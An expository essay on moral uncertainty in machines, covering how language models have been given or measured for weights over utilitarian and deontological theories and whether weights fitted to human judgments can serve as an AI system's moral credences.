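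The arithmetic is the same, but the comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion. To find out whether departments favoured men, we should look at each department's figures, since the overall rates compare different mixtures of departments. By the same reasoning, the robot should follow the theories' unanimous preference for saving the insulin. The mixtures at Berkeley also differed because of where people applied, and the robot's credences have no similar reason to differ. Act utilitarianism can't be more likely to be correct when the robot considers the insulin than when it considers the patient.

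The reversal also depends on where a theory's scale begins. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, they become 1 and 0, and the insulin still scores higher by the same amount. But the totals are now 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, so the robot saves the insulin. With fixed credences, the subtraction would lower both totals equally and leave the choice unchanged. So credences that vary by action require the theories to share a zero point as well as a unit, and Szabo and Modgil don't explain where that zero point would come from.

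A simpler solution is to keep the credences fixed and put the doubt about consequences into the scores. In the original story, the robot wrongly predicts that a military blockade will continue and keep insulin scarce. Utilitarianism can take the risk of such factual mistakes into account. Suppose the insulin will save 12 people if the blockade continues and nobody if it ends, while going to the patient will certainly save one. If the robot thinks the blockade has a 50% chance of continuing, utilitarianism favours the insulin by 6 expected lives to 1. If the robot distrusts its rushed forecast and uses a past rate of 5% instead, utilitarianism favours the patient by 1 expected life to 0.6. The credence in utilitarianism is 0.6 in both cases, and the robot never rejects an action that every theory prefers.

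This requires the robot to have some idea of how unreliable its forecasts are, and a small machine in a burning building may not have time to work that out. Its designers could reasonably tell it to follow a simple rule in emergencies, as resource-rational contractualism would allow. The rule would be a quick way to decide, and adopting it wouldn't require changing the robot's credence in any theory.

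## Weights over moral theories in language models

Szabo and Modgil stipulated that their robot had a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, but nobody writes such a number into an ordinary language model. Researchers have connected language models with moral weights in three ways. A designer can train one model per theory and choose how much weight each theory gets. A program can learn weights from a large set of judgments. A researcher can also give an existing model dilemmas and estimate from its answers how much it favours outcomes, rules or other considerations.

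### One model for each theory

In 2023 Takeshita and colleagues built what they believed was the first working version of Bogosian's proposal. They trained copies of DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, on three parts of ETHICS, a collection of short examples from crowdworkers. The utilitarian copy scores how pleasant a situation is. The deontological copy estimates the probability that an action is permissible for a human being. The virtue copy picks the word that best describes the action from a list of 695 character words, and the action's score is that word's positivity in a sentiment dictionary. The system normalises the three sets of scores and adds them with equal weights, which are based on the survey of philosophers.

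The researchers then tested the models on another part of ETHICS, everyday cases with commonsense labels that none of the three had trained on:

| Model | Agreement with commonsense labels |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Deontology | 71.5% |
| Utilitarianism | 76.5% |
| Virtue ethics | 77.1% |
| All three combined | 82.3% |

The combination does best, but this is not evidence that equal credences are right. If three judges with these accuracies made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be correct about 84% of the time, whatever theories they represented. Equal weights work well here because the models predict common sense about equally well.

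Takeshita and colleagues also compared their system with Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues had built in 2021 by the opposite method. Delphi was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a dataset of 1.75 million moral judgments. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), these judgments came mostly from educated crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi has no separate theories to weight, so any balance between outcomes and rules in its answers comes from the judgments it was trained on.

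Three doctoral students in philosophy looked at 20 pairs of actions and found 16 clear enough to judge. The combined system matched their judgments on 14 pairs, and Delphi matched them on 13. All three students thought that neither system would help an expert in ethics, and two thought that neither would help a non-expert, because neither gives reasons.

The authors' main argument for using theories is that a model trained on common sense can't correct common sense where it is wrong. Measuring agreement with commonsense labels can't test that advantage, and the authors acknowledge that a theory-based model shouldn't agree with such labels perfectly. They also didn't test moral dilemmas, even though the choice of credences would matter most where the theories conflict.

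They also acknowledge that the crowdworkers behind the training data weren't specialists and, for the utilitarian part, rated the well-being of only the person in the sentence, not of everyone affected. By that standard, a successful theft could score well because the thief enjoys it. A general-purpose model that had seen only 100 of these examples got 82.8% of the utilitarian test right, compared with 81.6% for the specially trained copy. The test seems to measure everyday knowledge of what people find pleasant more than a grasp of utilitarianism.

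### Learning which models to trust

A designer could estimate the weights from the judgments themselves instead of choosing them. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for several language models at once in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 42,501 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model scored each conflict from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable) under five perspectives: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense.

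The method assumes that each conflict is either acceptable or unacceptable from a given perspective. It also assumes that each model's scores follow one bell-shaped curve for acceptable conflicts and another for unacceptable ones, both cut off at 0 and 1. The algorithm starts with a guess about the curves and uses it to estimate the probability that each conflict is acceptable. It then re-estimates the curves from those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. A model whose two curves are far apart has more influence on the consensus, because its scores better distinguish acceptable conflicts from unacceptable ones.

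The last column, calculated from the published averages and spreads, shows the odds in favour of "acceptable" that a score of 0.65 from each model provides.

| Model | Average score, acceptable cases | Average score, unacceptable cases | Odds from a score of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.66 | 0.42 | 4.3 to 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.37 | 8.2 to 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 13 to 1 |
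| Llama 2 13B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 3.5 to 1 |

If all four models give 0.65, the method multiplies their odds. Starting from even odds, the result is about 1,600 to 1, a consensus probability above 99.9%, whereas a simple average would be 0.65. Multiplying is correct only if the models err independently, and models trained on much the same text probably share many errors.

When the researchers added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random, its extreme scores dominated the average of the models' scores, and it agreed with the group opinion more closely than the real models did. The researchers' own method gave the fake model little weight.

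Yuan and colleagues aim for "coherence over correctness" because, they argue, such conflicts rarely have an objectively correct answer. They count a model as reliable if its scores fit the group's overall pattern. They also retrained the model that fitted worst, Llama 2 13B, by adjusting its internal representations of the words for deontology and utilitarianism. Its agreement with the consensus, measured on a 100-point scale, rose from 38 to 59 for deontology and from 42 to 50 for utilitarianism. In a group of only Llama models, the same retraining reduced agreement, and the researchers concluded that this group had no real consensus to learn. However, the procedure would treat a single model's disagreement about deontology as a misunderstanding and try to remove it through training, even if that model were right.

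These weights measure trust in models. The method produces a separate consensus for each perspective and does not weigh deontology against utilitarianism, so a designer who wants a single verdict still has to supply credences in the theories.

### A dial for utilitarianism

Three of the same researchers have since built a tool that does weight the two theories (*Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026). The user sets a utilitarian weight α_U and a deontological weight α_D that sum to 1, and the tool changes the model's internal activity as the model writes.

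The program first looks for layers of the network where the same components help with both kinds of reasoning but pass their signals on to different units. Blocking one of these routes pushes the model towards the other theory. By comparing the model's activity with each route blocked, the program finds one direction in that activity for utilitarianism and one for deontology. The model's current state then gets a score on each direction, s_U and s_D, and the program makes the smallest change to the state that satisfies

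s_D − s_U = ln(α_D / α_U)

For weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the utilitarian score has to be 0.41 higher than the deontological one. The logit rule gave the same difference for a trolley case in which 60 of 100 people steer. A researcher inferred the difference from the answers in that case, whereas here the program sets it to get the desired proportions.

In the main test, the researchers give the model a real-life conflict and have it begin its reasoning with "From a". They then compare the probabilities that the next word is "utilitarian" or "deontological". They report that these probabilities reliably follow the chosen weights on three small open models, with little loss of general ability.

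A setting of 0.6 is therefore closest to a mixing probability for the model's stated kind of reasoning. Unlike a credence, it does not multiply any theory's score for an action. The test also does not show that the setting affects the model's verdicts, since a model could state utilitarian reasoning 60% of the time and still recommend the same action every time.

Other designers don't use such numbers. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), which concerns planning software rather than language models, lets stakeholders rank theories in order of priority. In its example, utilitarianism favours stealing insulin and an absolute prohibition favours waiting. If the prohibition ranks higher, no benefit can outweigh it. If the two rank equally, the ranking doesn't settle the choice, and the planner needs another method.

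### Models that become more utilitarian in groups

A language model that nobody has adjusted in this way still has some consistent moral leaning, which researchers have measured with tools made for people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. Models differed from one another and from a representative human sample, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. These concerns aren't moral theories, though, since a utilitarian and a deontologist might both care a great deal about fairness.

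Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, used sacrificial dilemmas, which relate more directly to the moral theories. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. Each group discussed a dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. Each copy rated how acceptable the proposed action was from 1 to 7.

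Groups accepted more harm for the greater good than models did alone. In dilemmas where the agent harms someone directly, as in the footbridge case, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. Ratings did not change significantly where the harm was indirect. The shift appeared in all six models, most strongly in Gemma 3, though GPT-4.1 showed it only in groups of three. A weight estimated from one copy of a model would therefore be inaccurate for a group of copies, even without retraining.

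Human groups shift in the same direction, and a previous study with the CNI model attributed this to greater sensitivity to consequences. The explanation for the language models is much less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues report that groups scored higher on impartial beneficence, the part of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale that measures concern for everyone equally. But if positive numbers in their table mean higher scores in groups, as they do elsewhere in the paper, impartial beneficence fell in five of the six models and acceptance of instrumental harm rose in five. Under either reading, the two estimates have opposite signs in every model, so at most one of the two changes in each model is toward utilitarianism.

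The results on the CNI dilemmas are inconclusive. Across all models, acceptance increased significantly only for actions that had the better outcome and also respected the norm. The paper attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences (a higher C), but that should also raise acceptance of beneficial actions that break a norm. GPT-4.1 did show that pattern, while groups of Llama 3.3 became more accepting of some actions with the worse outcome.

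### One firm answer about the kidney

Average ratings can hide how consistently a model gives the same answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, choices between kidney patients and compared their answers with those of people in earlier studies. In one set of 14 choices, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority. Across 60 runs of each model, the figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

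Models mostly agreed with people in easy cases. In the hard cases that Boerstler and colleagues designed, the models often chose the patient most people had passed over. They gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and less to the time a patient had waited.

Some models also choose by a single attribute. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People make more exceptions. The scores that Freedman and colleagues fitted imply that about two-thirds of people would choose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks over a 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has had skin cancer. For the DeepSeek models, the coefficient for age would have to be so large that drinking and health together could not outweigh it.

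The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it regularly in almost every case, but most models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing many answers from one model with one answer from each of many people. The comparison may seem unfair, but they argue that a hospital would consult a single system repeatedly, so the spread of its answers is what matters. That is a good reason to want a model that shows where the public is divided, but it doesn't show that the models are less uncertain than any individual, because Boerstler and colleagues found that individuals are fairly consistent too, even in the hard cases.

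The researchers trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested how accurately the models predicted ten more decisions from each person. Training improved the best model, Qwen3-14B, from 58% to 77%. A simple decision tree trained on the same decisions reached 78%, so the language model's broader knowledge gave it no advantage.

When the coin was available, the trained models began to choose it, but they did not learn when people are undecided. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

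### Adding randomness to 32 models

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar result for the Moral Machine, in which larger models agree with average human preferences but exaggerate them, turning a moderate preference into a nearly fixed rule. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, tried to correct this by making 32 open models less certain. They used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's connections. Dropout is normally used during training, but they applied it while the models were answering, switching off 5% or 10% of the attention weights, which control how much each word influences the others.

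Each model's nine Moral Machine preferences, such as sparing the young or sparing more lives, form a list of nine numbers. With 10% dropout, the distance between this list and the human one shrank for 24 of the 32 models, grew for seven and stayed the same for one. It fell from 0.70 to 0.55 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 1.81 to 1.30 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

The authors conclude that reducing overconfidence brings models closer to human judgment, but their own measure of uncertainty complicates this. It uses entropy, which is 0 bits when an answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely, and it has three parts:

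- total entropy, calculated from the average probability of each answer across all dilemmas;
- conditional entropy, the average uncertainty within each single dilemma;
- mutual information, the difference between the two, which shows how much the answer depends on the dilemma.

If a model gives "Case 1" a probability of 90% in every dilemma, its total and conditional entropy are both 0.47 bits, and its mutual information is 0. If it instead gives 90% to Case 1 in half the dilemmas and 90% to Case 2 in the rest, conditional entropy stays at 0.47 bits because the model is as confident about each dilemma as before, but total entropy rises to 1 bit and mutual information to 0.53 bits.

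Kwon and colleagues found that dropout raised total entropy and mutual information but left conditional entropy almost unchanged. The models that moved closer to people were mainly those whose mutual information rose most. On average, then, the models' answers depended more on the dilemma, without becoming more uncertain for individual dilemmas. Dropout may have weakened a tendency to favour one case number, though the study didn't test this explanation.

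A model can also move closer to the human averages while becoming worse at predicting individual players' choices. Moral Machine players spared the young about 75% of the time, a preference of 0.49. A model that always spares the young has a preference of 1. If a random quarter of its answers are flipped, its preference falls to 0.50, close to the players' 0.49, but its chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen player falls from about 75% to 62%.

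Three people compared answers from Qwen3-1.7B without knowing which version had produced them, and found the dropout version closer to their own choices. But Kwon and colleagues warn that a better score doesn't guarantee better agreement with human preferences, and that some model preferences, such as those about age and species, moved further from the human ones. They would rather have models learn uncertainty from data than add it when the models answer.

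### Doubt about an answer and doubt about a theory

Even if a model really does hesitate more, moral doubt may not be the cause, because the probability it gives an answer also depends on the question's wording and language. If that probability mainly reflected conflict between theories, most models should be less confident about some kinds of dilemma than others. People clearly prefer saving more lives but are divided over whether a car should swerve or stay on course, while most of the models in Kwon and colleagues' study were about equally confident about both. Confidence varied more between models than between moral questions, with the Gemma models generally confident and the Llama models much less so.

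Choosing to flip a coin in a kidney case is no clearer a sign of moral uncertainty, because someone completely convinced that all patients have an equal claim would flip it every time.

Firm answers don't rule out moral uncertainty either. A machine that maximises expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer each time in the same case, except in a tie, even if its credences are nearly equal. Its credences affect where its answer changes. In the trolley case, with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and a deontological penalty of 10 for steering, the machine steers when 0.6 times the net number of lives saved exceeds 4, so it starts steering at seven net lives saved.

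A machine with no moral uncertainty would behave identically if its single value function treated steering as being as bad as losing 6.7 lives. So would a machine with a credence of 0.5 and a penalty of 6.7. To infer a credence from a language model's answers, a researcher would first have to know each option's score under each theory, and the answers don't contain that information.

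## What the fitted weights in these studies measure

Even if nobody can infer people's credences from their answers alone, the fitted weights still measure something, which varies by study. The last column of the table shows what a weight of 0.6 means in each study.

| Study | Data | Theories or features | Kind of weight | Sum to 1? | Meaning of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conway and Gawronski | Congruent and incongruent dilemmas | Outcomes (U), rejection of harm (D) | Conditional probability | No | For D: people reject harm in 60% of the judgments that outcomes leave open |
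| Gawronski and colleagues | 24 dilemmas, about 200 people per study | Consequences, norms, inaction | Conditional probability | No | For N: the norm decides 60% of the judgments that consequences leave open |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 15.2 million decisions | 20 characters, 2 principles | Coefficient | No | One more such character multiplies the odds of saving that side by 1.8 |
| Kim and colleagues | 13 answers per player | 18 abstract features | One person's coefficient | No | The same, for that person |
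| Noothigattu and colleagues | 18.3 million comparisons | 23 features | Average coefficient | No | The voters average 0.6, though possibly no voter has that weight |
| Freedman and colleagues | 28 choices each by 289 people | 8 kinds of patient | Score | No | 37.5% would choose this patient over the top-scoring kind |
| Martinho and colleagues | 1,584 answers from 99 commuters | 3 classes | Population share | Yes | A randomly drawn commuter has a 60% chance of being in the class |
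| Levine and colleagues | Six answers each from 350 people | Outcomes, rules, universalisation | Share of people with a response pattern | Yes | 60% answered in that pattern |
| van Baar and colleagues | Repayments by 57 trustees | 4 strategies | Share of people assigned a strategy | Yes | The model assigns that strategy to 60% |

Even weights that sum to 1 need not be probabilities or shares. In the formula that van Baar and colleagues fit to each trustee, the weights are coefficients, Θ on money and 1 − Θ on the moral penalty. The formula predicts that a trustee who receives 40 tokens in an ordinary round keeps all 40 every time if his Θ is 0.5 or more, and returns 15 if it is 0.2. So a Θ of 0.6 doesn't mean that he acts greedily 60% of the time.

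### Three explanations of one percentage

Suppose again that 60 out of 100 people steer the trolley, where steering saves four lives on balance. At least three kinds of population would produce this result. The group could contain 60 convinced utilitarians and 40 people who never steer. Or everyone could pick a strategy at random each time, minimising deaths with probability 0.6 and otherwise following a rule against killing. Or everyone could share one value function, in which the four lives slightly outweigh a penalty for steering, and noise accounts for the 40 who stay on course.

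In all three cases, a randomly chosen person steers with probability 0.6. If each person answers once, the three explanations fit equally well, and a million more respondents wouldn't help. Asking different questions would:

| Explanation | Same answer when asked twice | Steer to save 1 on balance | Steer to save 4 | Steer to save 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed utilitarians and rule-followers | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
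| Random choice of strategy | 52% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Shared value function with noise | 52% | 30% | 60% | 93% |

The 52% is the chance of steering twice plus the chance of staying twice, or 0.6² + 0.4². The last row uses the coefficients fitted to the trolley case at the start, 0.42 per death and 1.26 for steering.

In practice, the share of people who answer the same way twice usually falls between 52% and 100%, because people with firm views also make slips. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 45 steer both times, 25 stay both times, and 30 change their answer. One explanation is that 66% are utilitarians, the rest are rule-followers, and everyone slips 18% of the time. Another is that half the people steer 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Both explanations reproduce all three numbers, because two answers per person give only two independent percentages, while a mixture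 of two groups has three unknowns: the size of one group and each group's chance of steering. A third answer would separate them, since 27% of people would steer exactly twice under the first and 22% under the second. All this assumes that people don't remember their earlier answers. If they do, and want to be consistent, they will look more like fixed types than they are.

Varying the number of lives separates random strategies from a shared value function only if the chance of using each strategy stays the same as the number changes. Resource-rational contractualism predicts that this chance will change, because higher stakes make it worth considering more than the rule. If people minimise deaths 30% of the time when one life is at stake, 60% when four are, and 93% when nine are, their answers will match the last row of the table perfectly.

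Which explanation is right matters for how a machine should be designed. Suppose steering would save five lives on balance. If 60% of people are convinced utilitarians, a machine that follows the majority steers. A machine that uses 0.6 and 0.4 as credences, with a deontological penalty of 10, stays on course, because it steers only to save at least seven lives. If people choose strategies at random, a machine that imitates them steers 60% of the time. If people share a value function, a machine that discards the noise always steers, because the penalty is worth only three lives. If steering would save only one life on balance, the majority machine would still steer, but the value-function machine would not.

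### Theories that agree and models that leave something out

A mixture model predicts an answer by adding up the predictions of its strategies:

P(answer) = Σₜ wₜ × Pₜ(answer)

If two strategies give the same prediction for every question in a study, the fit depends only on the sum of their weights. Weights of 0.5 and 0.3 then fit the answers exactly as well as 0.3 and 0.5. The software may still report a particular pair, but how it splits the sum depends on its starting values or prior assumptions, not on the answers.

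Van Baar and colleagues put 50 of their 57 trust game participants in one of the three groups that return half the money in an ordinary round. They point out that researchers could not estimate their model from a traditional trust game.

Leaving something out of a model can also create a weight for a theory that nobody holds. Suppose everyone is a utilitarian, but they don't quite believe the story. They accept that steering will kill the one person on the side track, but think it has only a one-in-four chance of saving the n people on the main track. If each expected death counts for 1.68, steering is worth

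1.68 × (n/4 − 1) = 0.42 × (n − 1) − 1.26

The right-hand side is the value function from the trolley case, with its penalty of three extra deaths for steering. A researcher who assumes that people believe the story would conclude that they weigh outcomes against a rule, and varying n would not reveal the mistake. Varying the number of people on the side track would help if the model's penalty is fixed, but not if the penalty applies once for each person killed, because the two formulas are then identical again. Few people would doubt the story this much, but even if they gave the plan an 80% chance of working, the fitted penalty would be a quarter of a death. The simplest remedy is to ask people what they expect to happen, as Levine and colleagues did in the fishing study.

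The component labelled deontological is particularly likely to absorb such errors, because deontology has no agreed list of duties, whereas utilitarianism specifies what to add up. In the earlier version of their Moral Machine work, Agrawal and colleagues mention that this lack of system makes deontological theories hard to evaluate as models of judgment. It also makes the theories easy to extend. The researchers built their deontological model to capture a reluctance to intervene that utilitarian calculation doesn't justify, but later also counted the preference for humans over animals as a deontological principle.

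Agrawal and colleagues interpret the special treatment of criminals in much the same way. Players might save a dog over a criminal because they think the criminal deserves to die, because they expect him to do harm later, or because they exclude criminals from the protection that other humans get. Agrawal and colleagues believe all three reasons play a part, but the criminal's low individual value already covers the first two, so they attribute the rest of the effect to exclusion. This is a reasonable guess, but it depends on the model having the right form. If fear of future crimes affects choices more when the alternative is a dog than when it is another person, a model with one fixed value for criminals will leave a remainder that looks like exclusion.

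### Testing a model on simulated answers

Modellers can find some of these problems before collecting data. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a practical guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, recommends two checks. In parameter recovery, the researcher simulates people with known weights, fits the model to their answers, and checks whether the fitted weights match the known ones. In model recovery, the researcher simulates data from each candidate model, fits all the candidates to each dataset, and counts how often the comparison selects the model that produced the data.

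Van Baar and colleagues ran the first check and found that the correlation between true and recovered values was 1.00 for Θ and 0.93 for Φ, so their game can measure both parameters well if people follow the formula.

Model recovery in the trolley case depends heavily on the study's design. Suppose people share the value function above, and a researcher asks 30 of them about saving three lives on balance and another 30 about saving five. The true rates of steering are 50% and 70%. The rival model, in which people choose a strategy at random, has one parameter fewer and predicts the same rate for both dilemmas. Using the AIC, the researcher would pick the true model only about 56% of the time, but almost always with 300 people per dilemma. If people did choose strategies at random, the researcher would wrongly pick the value function about 16% of the time, even with large samples.

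These checks cover only the models on the researcher's list. The two-coefficient model would easily pass a parameter recovery test, because the simulated people would all have a real penalty for steering and none would be utilitarians who doubt the story. A tougher test fits the model to simulated data that violate its assumptions. *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* does this for the true-and-error model, which psychologists use to separate people's real preferences from their slips. In studies that use it, each person answers the same question twice in one session, and the model counts any reversal as a slip, even if the person really changed their mind. The note simulates data from 57 models, some of which allow such changes, and finds the analysis robust to certain violations of this kind. For moral dilemmas, a similar test could simulate people who distrust the scenario, or who use a strategy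 missing from the model, and report which fitted weights become inaccurate as a result.

### Prediction and the way people judge

Cognitive modellers have a good argument that people sometimes use the theory behind a model that passes such tests and predicts answers well, at least when the model makes a prediction that its rivals don't. The fishing study is probably the best example. Levine and colleagues considered a pessimistic version of the outcome-based model, in which John assumes that everyone who wants the new hook will end up using it. Under this model, people would object to John's hook only when it might decide whether the fish died out, because with nineteen others using the hook the fish would die out anyway. Participants whose answers varied, however, mostly objected once the number of interested people passed the point where the fish would die out, and they kept objecting above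 it. When the researchers moved that point, the answers moved too, and one pair of parameters fitted both lakes.

Modellers can also use evidence other than the choices themselves. Levine and colleagues asked a separate group which reasons convincingly explained why John's action was wrong when all the others wanted the hook. Universalisation convinced 86%, unfairness 56% and harm 25%. Van Baar and colleagues divided the brain into 200 regions and looked at activity while trustees decided in the ordinary rounds. In 27 regions, trustees with similar values of Θ and Φ had similar patterns of activity, although three of the four strategies predict the same repayment in those rounds. Kim and colleagues regard slower answers in close Moral Machine dilemmas as evidence that their model captures how people resolve them.

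These findings leave room to doubt the conclusion. Many more people found universalisation convincing than seem to have used it, since only about a third of judgments changed with the number of interested people. The explanation question also told participants that the action was wrong, so those who disagreed had to explain a verdict they didn't share. The brain comparison included every pair of trustees, and Θ affects how much people return even in ordinary rounds, so some of the similarity in brain activity may come from similar choices. Slow answers in close cases fit almost any account in which hard choices take longer, including one in which people hesitate between two strategies.

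The sceptic has an even simpler argument from the Moral Machine results. Agrawal and colleagues' final choice model includes principles called deontological, but it is no more accurate than their large neural network, which is given only a description of the dilemma. Adding the six contrasts to the network's inputs made almost no difference in large samples, which suggests that it had already learned equivalents. High accuracy therefore can't show that players apply those principles, and the researchers themselves say that networks like theirs don't necessarily reveal the underlying cognitive process. A good reason to prefer the choice model is that named principles are easier to examine and test in new experiments. Those experiments show that players' answers follow certain patterns, but the patterns could have several causes.

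Even a correct account of the process may not involve a moral theory. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) draws on research on learning to distinguish two ways of valuing an action. One attaches value directly to kinds of action from past experience, while the other uses a mental model of the world to predict the action's consequences. If pushing people has usually ended badly, a person may come to feel that pushing is wrong in itself, and will still feel this when a push would save five lives. The distinction would give the two components of a hybrid model a psychological basis. But the deontological component would then measure the strength of a learned aversion, and someone could have a strong aversion to pushing while being convinced that utilitarianism is correct.

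The same gap exists for universalisation. Levine and colleagues told children aged 4 to 11 about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were less likely to say this was okay if all the other children in the story wanted a stone too, even though none of them would take one. The effect was modest, and most children who heard both versions gave the same answer to each. Still, some children seem to judge by what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, although very few four-year-olds can have a view on Kant's ethics or rule utilitarianism.

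## Whether fitted weights can serve as an AI system's moral credences

If researchers overcame all these difficulties and found that 60 out of 100 people judge as utilitarianism recommends, while the other 40 judge as a strict deontological theory recommends, the weight of 0.6 on utilitarianism would still only describe those people's judgments, and all 100 could be wrong. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that beliefs about the inferiority of women and the proper treatment of heretics were once widespread, in some cases almost universal. Weights fitted to people's judgments at the time would have been close to 1 for the almost universal beliefs, and a machine that used those weights as credences would have been nearly certain of them.

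Martinho and colleagues use population shares as credences without showing that a theory's share reflects how likely it is to be correct. One could argue that it does because people's judgments are evidence about which theory is correct. One could also defend the weights as a fair compromise, without claiming that they reflect correctness, or use people's answers only as a starting point for reflection.

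### Judgments as evidence

If a reliable witness reports that a theory is correct, we should become more confident in it, and Bayes' rule tells us by how much. Suppose exactly one of two theories is correct, and each person picks the correct one with probability p, independently of everyone else. If a people pick the first theory and b people pick the second, then

odds on the first theory = prior odds × (p / (1 − p))^(a − b)

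The odds are the credence in the first theory divided by the credence in the second. If p is 0.6, each vote for the first theory multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each vote against it divides them by 1.5. If 100 votes split 60–40, the first theory leads by 20 votes. With even prior odds, the final odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325 to 1, which is a credence of 0.9997 in the first theory.

In every row of this table, 60% of people favour the first theory. The columns give the credence in that theory for different values of p.

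| Split | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 6–4 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 60–40 | 0.0003 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.9997 |
| 600–400 | almost 0 | 0.50 | 0.9997 | almost 1 |

The credence equals the share in only one cell, where five people are each right 60% of the time, and that is a coincidence. If people are right half the time, their answers provide no evidence and the credence stays at 0.5. If they are right less than half the time, the machine should favour the theory that most of them reject.

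The final credence also depends on the prior. With p = 0.6, a machine that starts with a credence of 0.1 in the first theory ends up at 0.997 after the 60–40 split, but only at 0.14 after the 3–2 split.

This calculation is closely related to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the theorem, if jurors decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is even more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the jury grows. The majority is right about 98% of the time with 101 jurors who are each right 60% of the time, or with 10,001 jurors who are each right only 51% of the time. If each juror is instead more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong, and its chance of being right approaches 0 as the jury grows. With 101 jurors who are each right 40% of the time,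 the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

Applied to the millions of Moral Machine players, the theorem would justify near certainty in whatever most of them preferred, even if each player were only slightly more reliable than chance. This is a good reason to doubt its assumptions. If 1,000 people split 510–490, the lead is again 20, and the formula with p = 0.6 again gives 0.9997. Yet 1,000 independent people who are each right 60% of the time would almost never split so evenly, whichever theory is correct. A researcher who saw that split should conclude that the model of the judges is wrong, rather than become nearly certain of the theory the majority favored.

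### Shared errors

The most doubtful assumption is that people's errors are independent. People who grew up in the same culture can make the same mistake for the same reason, and asking more of them won't reveal it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a common upbringing makes each person favour utilitarianism with probability 0.6, whether or not it is correct. Otherwise, people are independent judges who are right 60% of the time. Allowing for this bias barely changes the probability of a 60–40 split for utilitarianism if utilitarianism is correct, but if it is incorrect, the split is still fairly likely when the bias is present. The odds on utilitarianism therefore fall from 3,325 to 1 to about 10 to 1, and the credence falls from 0.9997 to 0.91. A sample of ten million people with the same split would also give a credence of 0.91. If s is the chance of such a bias, no sample that splits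 60–40 can raise the credence above 1/(1 + s).

Many things could cause people to share errors in their moral judgments. Savulescu and colleagues mention research in which people's moods and the wording of the question influenced their answers to trolley dilemmas. They also quote the philosopher Peter Singer, who thinks our intuitive moral judgments probably come from discarded religious systems and from customs that once helped groups survive. Conversations with the same chatbot could also cause shared errors, since such conversations easily moved people's utilitarian and deontological scores.

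Agreement between cultures helps somewhat, because people with different upbringings are less likely to share a local prejudice. Savulescu and colleagues therefore give extra weight to an intuition held across many cultures, unless someone has traced it to a bias. But MacAskill and colleagues note that evolution can bias moral views too, and an evolved bias could be present in every culture.

### Who is reliable

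A more basic difficulty is that the survey answers alone cannot determine p. A 60–40 split is equally likely if utilitarianism is correct and people are right 60% of the time, or if the deontological theory is correct and people are right 40% of the time. A machine that considered these two possibilities equally likely before the survey would still have a credence of 0.5 in each afterward, however many people answered. So the survey supports utilitarianism only if there is a reason, apart from the answers, to believe people are better than chance at ethics.

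Researchers can test for overconfidence by asking people questions with known answers, but they can't do this for fundamental moral claims. MacAskill and colleagues report that, in other subjects, people who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time, and that most experts are as overconfident as everyone else. For moral claims, they suggest checking indirectly, by looking at whether people change their minds. Someone who is 99% confident in utilitarianism and rejects it a year later was probably too confident.

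The kidney studies allow a similar check on individual cases. In the hard cases that Boerstler and colleagues repeated, 12% to 14% of answers went against the participant's own usual choice. If each of those cases has one right answer, participants can't have been right more than about 88% of the time. They could have been right less often, because a person can make the same mistake consistently.

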